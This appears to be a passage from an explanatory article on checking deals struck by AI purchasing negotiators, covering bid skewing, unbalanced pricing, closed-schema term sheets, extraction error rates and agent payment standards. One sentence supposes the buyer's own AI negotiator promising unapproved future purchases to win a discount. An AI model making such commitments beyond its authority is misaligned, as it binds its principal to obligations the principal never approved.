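A 2014 EU directive on public procurement (2014/24/EU) lets public authorities compare bids by life-cycle cost, which covers buying, running, maintaining and disposing of a product. It can also include environmental damage if the authority can put a verifiable money value on it. The authority must announce in advance its method and the data bidders have to supply.

Suppose one printer costs €300 and €100 a year to run, and another costs €200 and €140 a year to run. Ignoring interest, the €300 printer is cheaper over five years, at €800 compared with €900, but more expensive over two, at €500 compared with €480. The result therefore depends on the assumed lifetime, which the authority chooses in most purchases. The running costs may come from the bidders, who gain by understating them. If the €300 printer actually costs €130 a year to run, it is more expensive over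 five years too.

*FAR Overhaul*, the rewritten text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, requires US civilian agencies to determine that the lowest price reflects the total cost, including operation and support, before they choose among acceptable offers on price alone.

### Scoring auctions

In a scoring auction, the buyer announces a formula that turns each offer into one number, and the best number wins. Yeon-Koo Che analysed these auctions in *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (1993). In a simple version of his model,

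score = *s*(*q*) − *p*

Here *p* is the price, *q* is the quality the seller promises, and *s*(*q*) is the credit in dollars that the formula gives for that quality. Sellers respond by offering the quality at which the credit most exceeds their own cost.

Warranty length can serve as the measure of quality. A one-year warranty is worth $6 per scanner to the buyer and costs the seller $2, while a two-year warranty is worth $9 and costs $6. If the formula credits each warranty with its true value to the buyer, the seller offers one year, because $6 − $2 is more than $9 − $6. If the formula mistakenly credits $12 for two years, the seller offers two, even though the extra year costs the seller $4 and is worth only $3 to the buyer. A wrong weight in a validator can therefore change what sellers offer, as well as which offer wins.

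Che also showed that a buyer can gain by crediting quality at less than its true value, because this reduces the profit that low-cost sellers earn from their advantage. The buyer has to commit to the formula, even if it would prefer a different offer after seeing them all.

Sellers in Che's auction model deliver the quality they promise, and the score contains no estimated quantities. Athey and Levin (2001), in *Information and Competition in U.S. Forest Service Timber Auctions*, note that such models have no equivalent of skewing, in which a bidder exploits errors in the buyer's estimates. A total-cost validator relies on many estimates, so skewing is a more serious threat to it than to Che's auction.

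### Quotes built around an estimate

Suppose the supplier of 200 scanners will also repair them at an hourly rate, and the buyer expects to need 10 hours. The supplier can choose between two quotes that look equally good:

| Quote | No repair hours | 10 hours (estimate) | 60 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $95 per scanner, $60 per hour | $19,000 | $19,600 | $22,600 |
| $88 per scanner, $200 per hour | $17,600 | $19,600 | $29,600 |

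If *r* is the hourly rate, *E* the estimated hours and *H* the actual hours, then

actual cost − estimated cost = *r* × (*H* − *E*)

A high rate multiplies any error in the estimate. A supplier that expects 60 hours will prefer the $88 quote, which also has the lower headline price. But if the scanners need no repairs, the supplier earns $1,400 less than with the $95 quote. Skewing is therefore a gamble unless the supplier knows more than the buyer.

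The supplier may also influence the result, because it has little reason to work quickly at $200 an hour. Athey and Levin discuss a similar problem in logging, where a company that has agreed to pay a high price for one kind of tree can gain by destroying low-quality logs of that kind instead of paying for them. A Forest Service official told them that the agency monitored cutting closely when bids were especially skewed.

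Keeping the estimate secret helps only a little, because the supplier can work it out if the AI negotiator reveals that it has no preference between the two quotes. The scanners cost $1,400 less under the $88 quote and each hour costs $140 more, so the buyer must expect 1,400/140 = 10 hours.

Recomputing the total cost with pessimistic inputs separates the two quotes. At 60 hours, the $95 quote stays within a worst-case limit of $23,000, while the $88 quote exceeds it by $6,600. The validator therefore accepts the $95 deal and sends the $88 deal to a person. This works only if somebody included 60 hours among the pessimistic inputs.

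### Evidence from timber sales

The US Forest Service sells companies the right to cut trees. It estimates how much timber of each species is on a tract, and companies bid a price per unit for each species. The company whose prices give the highest total for the estimated amounts wins, but it pays for the amounts it actually cuts.

In an example from Athey and Levin, the agency believes a tract is half Douglas fir and half western hemlock, but a company's survey finds 60% fir. The company could bid $100 for each species, or $50 for fir and $150 for hemlock. Both bids average $100 on the agency's estimate, but the company expects to pay an average of $90 under the skewed bid.

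A study of 697 timber auctions in Oregon and Washington, using data from 1976 to 1990, compared the bids with the timber later removed. Winners paid about $3.50 less per thousand board feet than they had bid, on an average bid of $125. They skewed their bids in the profitable direction in 58% of sales.

The companies seem to have had information that the agency lacked. In the 480 sales where the agency's estimate was wrong by more than 2.5 percentage points, 233 winners skewed their bids substantially in the profitable direction and 138 in the unprofitable one. In the other 217 sales, where there was little to exploit, the split was almost even, at 87 and 82.

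Competition protected the agency from most of the damage. When the estimate was wrong by a further 5 percentage points, the winning bid rose by about $3.22 per thousand board feet, and the actual payment fell by only $0.76, too little to distinguish from no change. Bidders who expected to pay less than their bids had to bid more to win. But auctions in the region attracted about five bidders on average, and a buyer negotiating with a single repair supplier can't rely on that competition.

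Skewing can also make the formula pick the wrong winner. In 17% of the sales, a losing bid would have brought in more money on the timber actually cut. Together, these differences came to about 1.7% of revenue. Athey and Levin caution that the agency might not have been able to collect this money, because different rules would have led to different bids.

### Evidence from bridge repairs

*Scaling Auctions as Insurance* (Bolotnyy and Vasserman, 2023) studies a purchase closer to the scanner example. Massachusetts asks construction firms for a unit price on every item in a bridge project. It chooses a winner by multiplying each price by its own estimate of the quantity needed and adding up the results, but it pays for the quantities actually used. Slides for the same study (Bolotnyy and Vasserman, 2022) give the example of a job that needs concrete and traffic cones. The state estimates 10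 tons and 20 cones, while the firm expects 12 tons and 16 cones and has costs of $12 a ton and $18 a cone.

| Unit prices | Total on the state's estimates | Expected payment | Firm's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concrete $12, cones $19 | $500 | $448 | $16 |
| Concrete $40, cones $5 | $500 | $560 | $128 |

The two bids have the same chance of winning, but the skewed one costs the state $112 more on average.

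In data on 440 bridge projects from 1998 to 2016, winning firms bid relatively more on items whose quantities later exceeded the estimates. They also added smaller mark-ups to items with uncertain quantities, which suggests they were avoiding risk. A firm that bids $5 for cones that cost it $18 each loses heavily if the job needs far more of them than expected. Many of these firms are small, so such a loss could hurt them badly.

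That aversion to risk limits how far firms skew their bids, but it also raises the price they ask. Making quantities more predictable could lower the price of a typical auction by 14.5%, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2023). This estimate comes from simulated bidding, not a trial. The model assumes that all bidders have the same beliefs about quantities and can't influence those quantities, so it doesn't cover a repair supplier that controls its own hours.

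### The US rule on unbalanced pricing

Federal buyers in the United States have to check offers for unbalanced pricing, which means the total is acceptable but the price of one or more line items is significantly too high or too low. The rule is now at 15.404-6 in *FAR Overhaul*. Its old number, 15.404-1(g), still appears in *14.408-2 Responsible bidder-reasonableness of price*, a rule on sealed bids. According to Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026), virtually all federal agencies have adopted the overhauled text as a departure from the codified regulation. Regulators proposed a formal revision of Part 15 in September 2026 but set no date for a final rule.

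The rule identifies three situations where the risk is greatest:

- start-up work or first samples have their own lines, so a supplier can collect much of its money early;
- the initial quantity and optional later quantities have separate prices;
- the buyer evaluates offers on estimated quantities but will order the real quantities later.

The repair quote belongs in the last group. A supplier could exploit the second group by selling 200 scanners cheaply and charging much more for an optional extra 100. A validator that priced only the initial order would miss this, even if the buyer was almost certain to need the extra scanners.

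The buyer must analyse every offer that has separately priced lines. If it finds an imbalance between the prices, it has to consider the risks and whether it would pay unreasonably high prices. It may then reject the offer, but the imbalance alone doesn't require rejection. An unusual price can have an honest explanation. For example, a supplier with spare repair staff might charge little per hour.

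To detect an imbalance, a checker needs something to compare each line's price with. Wifcon's *Unbalanced Pricing* reproduces a dispute in which an agency defended its finding that a bidder's prices for three management positions were unbalanced. The three prices had stood out when the agency compared them with its own estimate and the other bidders' labour rates. A company's validator could compare each line with past invoices and rival quotes.

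### Defences and their costs

The Forest Service adopted a numerical defence in 1993. For any one species, the ratio of the bid to the minimum price can't be more than twice the ratio for the whole bid. Suppose the scanner buyer applies this rule with reference prices of $100 per scanner and $60 per repair hour. The order would cost $20,600 at those prices, so a quote of $19,600 has an overall ratio of 0.95. The hourly rate can be at most 1.90 times $60, or $114, so the $200 rate breaks the rule.

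The supplier could still skew its prices within the rule by quoting $92.30 per scanner and $114 per hour. The estimated total would again be $19,600, but 60 hours of repairs would bring it to $25,300. That is $4,300 less than under the $88 quote but $2,700 more than under the $95 quote.

In their slides, Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimate that a minimum unit price of 25% of the market rate would save the state about 3.2%. Firms couldn't bid extremely low on some items, so they would take less risk and ask for less compensation for it.

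A more drastic defence is to demand one fixed price for everything. The buyer would then pay the same for 10 repair hours as for 60, so skewing would be pointless. But the supplier would bear the whole risk and charge for it. According to the slides, fixed-price contracts for the Massachusetts bridges would cost 86.8% more for the median project. Scanner repairs are probably much less uncertain than bridge repairs, so the extra charge should be smaller. The buyer can find out how large it is by asking for both kinds of quote.

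Athey and Levin also describe a compromise in some construction contracts, which let the parties renegotiate a unit price if the actual quantity differs from the estimate by more than a fixed amount. For the scanners, the contract could instead set the rates in advance, at $200 an hour for the first 20 hours and $60 an hour after that. Sixty hours would then cost $6,400 instead of $12,000. A validator can price set rates more easily than a promise to renegotiate.

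### The cost of rejecting good deals

Every extra limit and cautious estimate also blocks some deals that the principal would have wanted. The 210-scanner maximum, for example, would rule out a deal for 250 scanners at $85 each. With Offer A's other terms, that deal would have a total cost of $18,997, which is $1,555 less than Offer A's.

Setting every input to its worst value at once causes the same problem. If five independent things each have a 10% chance of going badly, all five go badly only once in 100,000 deals. A validator that rejected deals on that basis would turn down almost everything. But the risks may not be independent, because a supplier close to bankruptcy may deliver late, send faulty goods and fail to honour its warranty. It is better to test a few plausible combinations of bad outcomes, and to escalate a deal that fails them instead of rejecting it.

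Rejecting a deal can cost money even when a better offer exists. The scanner buyer spends $150 on rentals each week. If it rejects a deal at $22,300 and finds one at $22,000 three weeks later, it has spent $22,450. Xu and Zhu's planner allows for this by counting the loss from an unfilled order as a drawback of a low price cap. A validator could allow for it by raising its ceiling as the deadline approaches, or by escalating deals that exceed the ceiling by less than the likely error in the estimates.

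How often to involve a person depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose accepting a bad deal loses $2,000, rejecting a good one loses $700, and a review costs $80 and always gives the right answer. If *h* is the chance that the deal is bad, the expected costs are:

- accept: $2,000 × *h*
- reject: $700 × (1 − *h*)
- escalate: $80

Accepting is cheapest when *h* is below 4%, rejecting when it is above about 89%, and escalating in between. If a review cost $600, escalating would never be cheapest, and the validator should accept when *h* is below 26% and reject when it is above. Real reviewers make mistakes, especially if they see hundreds of cases a day, so the true range for escalating is narrower than the one given here.

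A company has to estimate *h* from experience, and it learns much more from the deals it accepts than from the ones it rejects. It can eventually compare an accepted deal's invoices and repair bills with the forecast, but it has only the validator's estimate for a rejected deal. To check for false rejections, a person could review a random sample of rejected deals. If 5 out of 20 turned out to be good deals, the best estimate for 400 rejections would be 100, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 195.

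## Term sheets with fixed fields

The total-cost validator can price Offer B only after somebody turns the supplier's message into numbers. Suppose the supplier writes, "We can do 250 at $96 with our usual handling, support included, and you'll have them in about six weeks." Someone who had followed the negotiation might know that "support included" means a compulsory plan at $900 a year, but someone who saw only this message could reasonably think support was free. The message also leaves out the handling fee and the latest delivery date.

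Ordinary software can't resolve phrases like these. A language model could guess what they mean, but then the final check would depend on a model's judgement again, and the supplier could influence that judgement through its wording. A term sheet avoids this because every field has a fixed type and unit, and nothing else the supplier writes affects the calculation.

### A term sheet for Offer B

The example term sheet below has 12 fields. Offer B's supplier didn't originally mention late-delivery damages, returns or liability, so the last column assumes that the AI negotiator asked about them and got answers.

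| Field | Type and unit | Permitted values | Offer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unit price | dollars per scanner | more than 0 | 96.00 |
| Quantity | scanners the buyer must take | whole number, at least 1 | 250 |
| Compulsory fees | list of name, dollars and basis | basis: per order or per scanner; or "none" | handling, 6.00, per scanner |
| Transport and duty | place; dollars | full address; an amount or a finite maximum | buyer's warehouse, 0.00 |
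| Payment schedule | list of share, starting event and days after it | shares total 100%; event: signature, delivery or invoice | 100%, signature, 0 |
| Delivery | days from signature to the latest arrival | whole number | 42 |
| Late-delivery damages | dollars per week; maximum in dollars | amounts, or "none" | none |
| Warranty | days from delivery; whether it replaces all other warranties | whole number; yes or no | 90, yes |
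| Bundled items | list of item, dollars, period and whether compulsory | period: once, monthly or yearly; yes or no; or "none" | support plan, 900.00, yearly, yes |
| Renewal | first term in months; renewal length in months; number of renewals; days' notice; yearly price increase; exit fee | numbers; "unlimited" for renewals; "rest of period" for the exit fee; or "none" | 12, 12, unlimited, 60, 0%, rest of period |
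| Returns | days from delivery; restocking fee as a percentage | numbers, or "none" | none |
| Seller's liability | maximum in dollars | an amount, or "unlimited" | 24,000.00 |

"None" under returns means that the supplier has refused to take the scanners back, while a blank means that nobody has settled the question. "Unlimited" is also a valid entry, because the validator can reject a bad deal only if the sheet can record it.

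The buyer's own facts, such as its failure rate and sales tax tables, stay in a separate file that the supplier never sees.

Units need more care than they usually get. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for payments by AI agents. Its page on payment limits, *Payment Mandate*, defines the largest permitted payment as a whole number of cents, but its example sets the limit at 100.50, which presumably means $100.50. Software that followed the definition and dropped the decimals would enforce a limit of $1. The page also defines a budget for repeated payments as a plain number with no stated unit, and gives 1000.00 as the example.

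The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for orders between shopping software and merchants, doesn't let either side convert a quantity without telling the other. In an example from UCP's *Checkout Capability*, a customer's software orders 2.75 pounds of steel fasteners from a supplier that sells them by the kilogram. The supplier can convert the order to 1.25 kg and attach a warning, or reject it and name the correct unit. If the supplier read 2.75 as kilograms, the customer would pay $35.72 instead of $16.24.

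### The closed schema and three hard cases

A closed schema is a term-sheet format in which every term must have a field and every field must have a value. Software can enforce this by rejecting unknown fields and blanks. These checks cover only the sheet, so the contract also has to state that the sheet contains the parties' whole commercial agreement and overrides anything that conflicts with it. Otherwise, even if the sheet were complete, the contract could contain terms that the software never received.

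Nobody mentioned returns in the original offer. An open format would accept the sheet without them, and the validator would price the deal as if returns didn't matter. Under a closed schema, the sheet stays incomplete until the supplier answers, and the validator can price even an answer of "none".

A schema covers only the terms its designer thought of. For example, the supplier's printed conditions might forbid the buyer from using rival suppliers, which none of the 12 fields covers. The buyer's software should therefore refuse any attached conditions that a person hasn't already approved.

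A promise made only in conversation is harder to handle, because it may be sincere. Suppose the supplier writes that it will replace anything that breaks in the first year, but the warranty field says 90 days. The validator should price a 90-day warranty. Under American law, a party that has signed a complete written agreement generally can't rely on an earlier promise that contradicts it, although there are exceptions for fraud.

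The negotiator should ask the supplier to change the field to 365 days, which would be worth about $430 to the buyer. A supplier that meant what it wrote has little reason to refuse. The same rule gives the buyer some protection from its own negotiator, which might try to win a discount by promising to buy another 500 scanners next year.

The third case is a fee that depends on another document, such as "handling at our current rates" with a link to a rate card. Today's rate is $6 per scanner. If the supplier is allowed to change the card before delivery and raises the rate to $9, the buyer pays $750 more. The specimen sheet doesn't allow a link as a value, so the negotiator has to read the card and propose $6 as a fixed amount. If the supplier wants to keep the link, it can agree to a maximum.

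Some documents, such as technical specifications, are too long to copy into a term sheet. For these, the sheet can record a digital fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the exact text. Changing one character changes the code, so neither side can alter the document unnoticed, but someone still has to read the document before the buyer signs.

### What the law supplies when a term is missing

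When a contract leaves out a term, the law often supplies one. Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, for example, provides default terms for sales of goods in every US state except Louisiana.

| Missing term | Usual default | Effect on a scanner buyer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | none; courts generally enforce only the quantity stated in writing | may have no enforceable order |
| Price | a reasonable price at the time of delivery | may owe more than $100 per scanner |
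| Place of delivery | the seller's place of business | has to arrange and pay for transport |
| Delivery date | a reasonable time | may have to accept scanners in week six |
| Payment date | when the buyer receives the goods | gets no time to pay after delivery |
| Warranty | a merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose | has some protection against defective scanners |

The parties' earlier dealings and the customs of their trade can change these defaults. Many international sales between businesses fall under a United Nations convention that has its own rules.

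A default can be worse or better for the buyer than the term it replaces. If Offer A's contract omitted the payment date, the buyer would owe the money on delivery instead of 30 days later, which would cost it $168 in present value. If Offer B's contract omitted the date, the buyer would pay for the goods and handling on delivery instead of at signature, saving $290.

The warranty works similarly. Offer B's 90-day warranty replaces all others, so the buyer gives up the protection the law would otherwise provide. With no warranty clause, the buyer would usually have four years from delivery to sue over scanners that weren't fit for ordinary use. But the buyer would have to prove that the fault existed on delivery, which is difficult if a scanner fails after 18 months. The right figure for a missing warranty is therefore uncertain, but storing the blank as zero days would be wrong.

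A validator can ask the supplier for a missing term in one message, which is simpler than trying to price the default. A default such as "a reasonable time" isn't a number, and the software may not be able to tell which country's law applies.

### Structured proposals beside messages

The simplest way to fill in a term sheet is to have both sides bargain with it. Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026), in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, used this arrangement for simulated job negotiations between a hiring manager and a candidate. The two agents bargained over issues such as salary, signing bonus, holiday and start date. In each turn an agent sent four things:

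1. a message in ordinary language;
2. an offer with a value for each issue, or an empty offer;
3. a yes-or-no entry for accepting the other side's latest offer;
4. a yes-or-no entry for walking away.

Every issue had a fixed list of possible values, and the accepted offer was the agreement. Software therefore didn't have to work out from the messages whether the agents had a deal or what it contained.

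Agents built on GPT-5.1-chat-latest handled the format well when limited to five to nine turns, reaching agreement in 98% to 100% of negotiations. They did badly when the limit was four to six minutes and each message used up time at 150 words a minute. Agents that learned the limit only at the start agreed in 4% of negotiations, compared with 32% for agents that also saw the remaining time at every turn. The offers were about equally good. A buyer whose supplier's offer expires at noon should therefore have its software show the negotiator the remaining time at every turn.

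Sehgal and colleagues changed the clock but not the format, so their study doesn't measure the effect of the fields. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, compared the formats directly. Two agents divided 100 units of item A and 100 units of item B. One agent valued A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. Their maximum combined score was 400 points, which they would reach if each took all of its preferred item. Splitting both items evenly would earn them 300, or 75% of the maximum.

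The agents bargained in free text, in structured messages, or in structured messages that software checked before passing them on. The software returned any message that broke a rule, such as an offer with the wrong turn number. Each combination of model and format had 30 trials.

| Format | Llama 3.1 8B: deals | Share of maximum points | Llama 4 Scout: deals | Share of maximum points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
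| Free text | 90.0% | 75.3% | 93.3% | 76.1% |
| Structured | 100% | 75.8% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Structured and checked | 100% | 78.2% | 100% | 82.8% |

(The shares of maximum points cover only the trials that ended in a deal.)

Software counted a free-text trial as a deal if it found set wording, such as the word ACCEPT on its own line. Albayaydh and Zhao read the smaller model's three supposed failures and found that two were real agreements. One agent had confirmed "the agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word, and another had put the word on the same line as the numbers. In the third trial, the agent accepted its own counter-offer. With the two agreements counted, the success rate was about 97%. An earlier version of the software had given a rate of 70%.

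The difference between 29 deals and 30 is too small to show that fixed fields help agents agree. The larger model's gain in points is more convincing, but its instructions changed along with the format, so the format may not be the cause. The parser's mistakes offer the clearest lesson, because a buyer whose software made them would have lost track of two contracts out of 30. A current language model would probably have understood both.

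Fixed fields don't always make negotiation easier. Albayaydh and Zhao also asked three agents to divide five tasks using a strict structured format, and only 1 of 24 trials succeeded. They suspect that the task was too hard for the model and that there were too few rounds, but they had no transcripts to check this against.

A company that adopts structured proposals should keep the messages too, because agents that exchanged only numbers captured slightly less value in Liang and Xu's experiment. A message can then conflict with a field. For example, a supplier's agent might write "two-year warranty" but enter 90 days, either by mistake or on purpose. If the supplier has accepted the rule that only the fields count, the buyer should price the 90-day warranty. The software can also alert the negotiator when a number in the message differs from the one in the field.

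### Extracting terms from prose

Many suppliers will keep sending terms in emails and PDFs, so a model has to extract them. An early test of this was the 2021 CUAD dataset, which contains 510 commercial contracts with labels for 41 kinds of clause, including renewal terms, notice periods, warranty durations and minimum commitments. When the best model in the original study was set to find 80% of the relevant clauses, only about 44% of the passages it flagged were correct.

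Language models have improved a lot since then. A manual check found no errors by ContractSim's parser, but contracts between real companies are messier than its simulated ones. After finding a clause, the model also has to convert a phrase like "no later than two months before the anniversary" into a number of days.

Even a small error rate per field makes an error somewhere on the sheet much more likely. If a model reads each field correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, it gets all 12 fields right with probability *a*¹². The specimen sheet contains 26 values because some fields hold several, including six in the renewal field. The last column applies the same accuracy to each value.

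| Accuracy | All 12 fields right | All 26 values right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 28% | 6% |
| 95% | 54% | 26% |
| 99% | 89% | 77% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

If errors are independent, a model needs an accuracy of about 99.6% per field to get 95% of 12-field sheets completely right. But errors may not be independent, because a badly written contract can cause several at once. At 95% accuracy per field, the share of perfect sheets could be as low as 40%, if no sheet had more than one error, or as high as 95%, if all the errors fell in the same 5% of sheets.

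The validator can check the sheet against the supplier's stated total. For Offer B, the goods, handling and support plan should add up to $26,400. This catches most errors in the price, quantity, fees, transport charges and bundled items, but not in the other seven fields, which don't affect the total. If each of those fields is 99% accurate, about 7% of sheets would have an error in at least one of them.

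A second model could fill in the sheet separately. If both models were 99% accurate on each field and their errors were independent, the two sheets would differ about 21% of the time, and a person could check those. Both models would be wrong about the same field in only about 0.1% of sheets. In practice the figure would be higher, because an ambiguous sentence can mislead both models in the same way.

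The negotiator can also send the completed sheet back for the supplier to sign, so that the sheet becomes the agreement. The supplier will probably correct an error that hurts it, such as a 900-day warranty. It has less reason to correct a 30-day warranty when it had offered 90. The supplier will therefore remove mainly the errors that favour the buyer, and the buyer still has to look for the others. The buyer can estimate how many remain by checking a sample of sheets by hand. If 100 sheets contain no error in the notice period, the true error rate for that field is probably below 3%.

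### Payment mandates

Several technical standards already record parts of a deal in fixed fields. Google announced one of them, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, and further work on it is moving to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for authentication standards, according to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

AP2's central record is the mandate, a digitally signed statement of what an agent may do. A user who will be away signs an "open" mandate with limits, and the agent later signs a "closed" one for a specific purchase. ("Closed" here means final and is unrelated to a closed schema.) The merchant and the payment companies then check that the purchase is within the limits. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires these checks to run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses a language model elsewhere in the transaction.

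The payment limits cover the amount, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, who receives the money, the payment method and the payment date. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* adds lists of permitted merchants and of items with their quantities. The purchase must match the item list exactly, so an extra item makes it fail.

A term sheet with fixed fields is a much better defence than a cap on the unit price. Suppose the scanner buyer signs a mandate for exactly 200 scanners and a payment of at most $25,000. Offer B would fail because it contains 250 scanners, includes a support plan that the mandate doesn't list, and requires a payment of $26,400.

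But suppose the supplier then drops the minimum and the support plan. The payment falls to $20,400 for 200 scanners with handling, and the mandate permits it. The later delivery and shorter warranty still cost the buyer $1,600, and AP2 defines no limit for either.

The limits on repeated payments don't protect the buyer against renewals, because they restrict what the agent may pay, but not what the contract obliges the buyer to pay. For example, a user can allow an agent to make one payment a month, with at most 12 payments and a total of $1,000. If Offer B's support plan renews for $900 and the mandate blocks the payment, the buyer may still owe the $900.

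Developers can add new kinds of limit to AP2 by specifying a name, a data format and a rule for checking it. A "warranty of at least 365 days" would be easy to define, but checking it would require the merchant's checkout to give the warranty length as a number. The sample checkout in AP2's documentation describes shipping as "Standard Shipping" and returns as "30-day returns", both in free text. The returns text doesn't specify when the 30 days start, who pays the postage or whether there is a restocking fee.

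The merchant signs the whole checkout, including that text, and the UCP extension for AP2 requires the agent's mandate to contain it. In a dispute, the buyer could use this to prove what the merchant had written, but it doesn't help in deciding beforehand whether the terms are worth accepting.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) has a similar purpose. It links signed records from the card provider to the user and from the user to the agent, so that a merchant can verify the agent's authority. Mastercard released the open specification in March 2026, and it was still a version 0.1 draft in April. Software enforces the limits on the amount, payee and merchant, but the product's name, brand, colour and size are only for information. A draft submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body, lists the specification's other limits: permitted items, budgets, repeated payments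 and a link between the two mandates.

### Checkout formats

Unlike a mandate, which records what the buyer permits, a checkout records what the merchant offers. Every UCP checkout must include totals, which the merchant's software must calculate with fixed rules. Google's *原生结账 REST API 实现*, a Chinese-language guide for merchants, explains that since the April 2026 version a merchant can give a type of charge any name, enter discounts as negative amounts and split a fee into parts, such as a service fee and a recycling fee.

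The validator can calculate the payable price even when charges are named freely, because an unfamiliar "site readiness charge" of $300 still adds $300 to the total. It needs to interpret a charge only if the charge might recur or change later.

UCP is less strict about everything that follows payment. Delivery details are in an optional extension, partly because digital goods don't need them. A field for policies such as returns is also optional, and a merchant that leaves it empty refers the buyer to linked documents instead. The contract can then depend on a web page, as in the rate-card example, and the validator has no value to read.

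When a merchant's software can't finish a purchase automatically, UCP lets it send the buyer to a web page to continue. Documented reasons include a missing delivery date and an order above a set value. AP2 has a comparable error message for a limit that the merchant can't resolve, which brings the user back to approve the purchase. A buyer's validator could escalate a deal in the same ways.

StateSet, in a guide to a different checkout interface for agents, also makes totals and links compulsory and the selected delivery option optional.

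The table compares the formats. Its first two columns cover limits a buyer can set in advance, and the last covers what a merchant can state.

| Non-price term | AP2 limits | Verifiable Intent limits | UCP checkout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantity | exact number of each item | list of permitted items | number with a unit |
| Fees | only through the payment limit | only through the payment limit | included in compulsory totals |
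| Payment dates | earliest and latest date | none | no basic field |
| Renewal | limits on repeated payments | limits on repeated payments | no basic field |
| Delivery | none | none | optional extension |
| Warranty | none | none | optional policy or linked document |
| Bundled items | extra items fail | list of permitted items | separate lines |
| Returns | none | none | optional policy or linked document |
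| Seller's liability | none | none | linked terms of service |

The formats have these gaps because they are meant to show payment companies whether a user authorised a payment, and most shoppers buy one item at a posted price under the shop's usual terms. A warranty field wouldn't be technically difficult to add. PayPal, for example, already has separate fields for the start date of a billing cycle and the set-up fee of a recurring plan.

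### Cover pages of standard contracts

Standard contracts cover many of the terms that payment formats leave out. Common Paper, which publishes free contracts for software companies, puts the terms that vary between deals on a cover page and keeps the rest in fixed text. The cover page of its cloud service agreement includes fields for the fees, payment process, subscription period and limit on liability.

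The fixed text also defines a blank in any of these entries as "none" or "not applicable", and the clause that uses the entry doesn't apply. A blank limit on liability could therefore mean no limit, and software that stored it as $0 would record almost the opposite.

A cover page is easier for software to process than a full contract, but lawyers designed it for people. The parties can write a sentence where a validator would need a number, and they can amend the fixed text. The cloud agreement also doesn't need a field for the delivery date of goods such as scanners.

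A company could combine the two approaches by using its 12-field sheet as the cover page and having a lawyer approve one set of standard terms to go behind it. The standard terms would cover matters that rarely change, such as which law applies, and state that the sheet prevails in a conflict. The validator would then need to read only the sheet, if the supplier accepted the standard terms without changes. Large suppliers often insist on their own contracts, so this will work best for buyers with some bargaining power.

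### Useful terms that have no field

The main objection to a closed schema is that it can exclude good ideas. Suppose Offer B's supplier proposes to lend the buyer 200 used scanners until the new ones arrive. The loan would save six weeks of rental payments, or $900, and might cost the supplier almost nothing. The sheet has no field for the loan, so the validator can't accept a deal that includes it.

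The validator can still send the deal to a person. It can first price the 12 ordinary fields and report, for example, that the deal is $300 over the ceiling, not counting the loan. The reviewer then only has to decide whether the loan is worth more than $300 to the buyer. At the earlier figure of $80 per review, the review is clearly worth doing.

Reviewing unusual terms may not be worth the cost for small purchases. If 10% of a company's 10,000 orders contained an unusual term, reviewing those 1,000 orders at $80 each would cost $80,000, or an average of $8 across all 10,000 orders. That is negligible for orders of $20,000 but far too much for orders of $50. On the smallest orders, the negotiator should decline unusual terms and ask for an offer without them.

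If suppliers keep proposing loans, the company can add a field for them. But each new field makes it slightly less likely that the whole sheet is correct. If each field has a 99% chance of being correct, about 89% of sheets with 12 fields will have no errors, compared with 88% of sheets with 13. The company should therefore add fields only for terms that come up often.

Sending unusual terms to a person only partly answers the objection. If an ordinary offer gets a reply in seconds and an unusual one waits two days for a reviewer, suppliers will learn to stop making unusual offers, and the company won't know what it has missed. The company could have the negotiator ask each large supplier, before bargaining starts, whether anything outside the form would lower the price, and pass the answers to its buyers. For a purchase such as a joint research project, where most of the value is in terms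 that no form would have a field for, people should negotiate the deal themselves and use the sheet only to check the payments.
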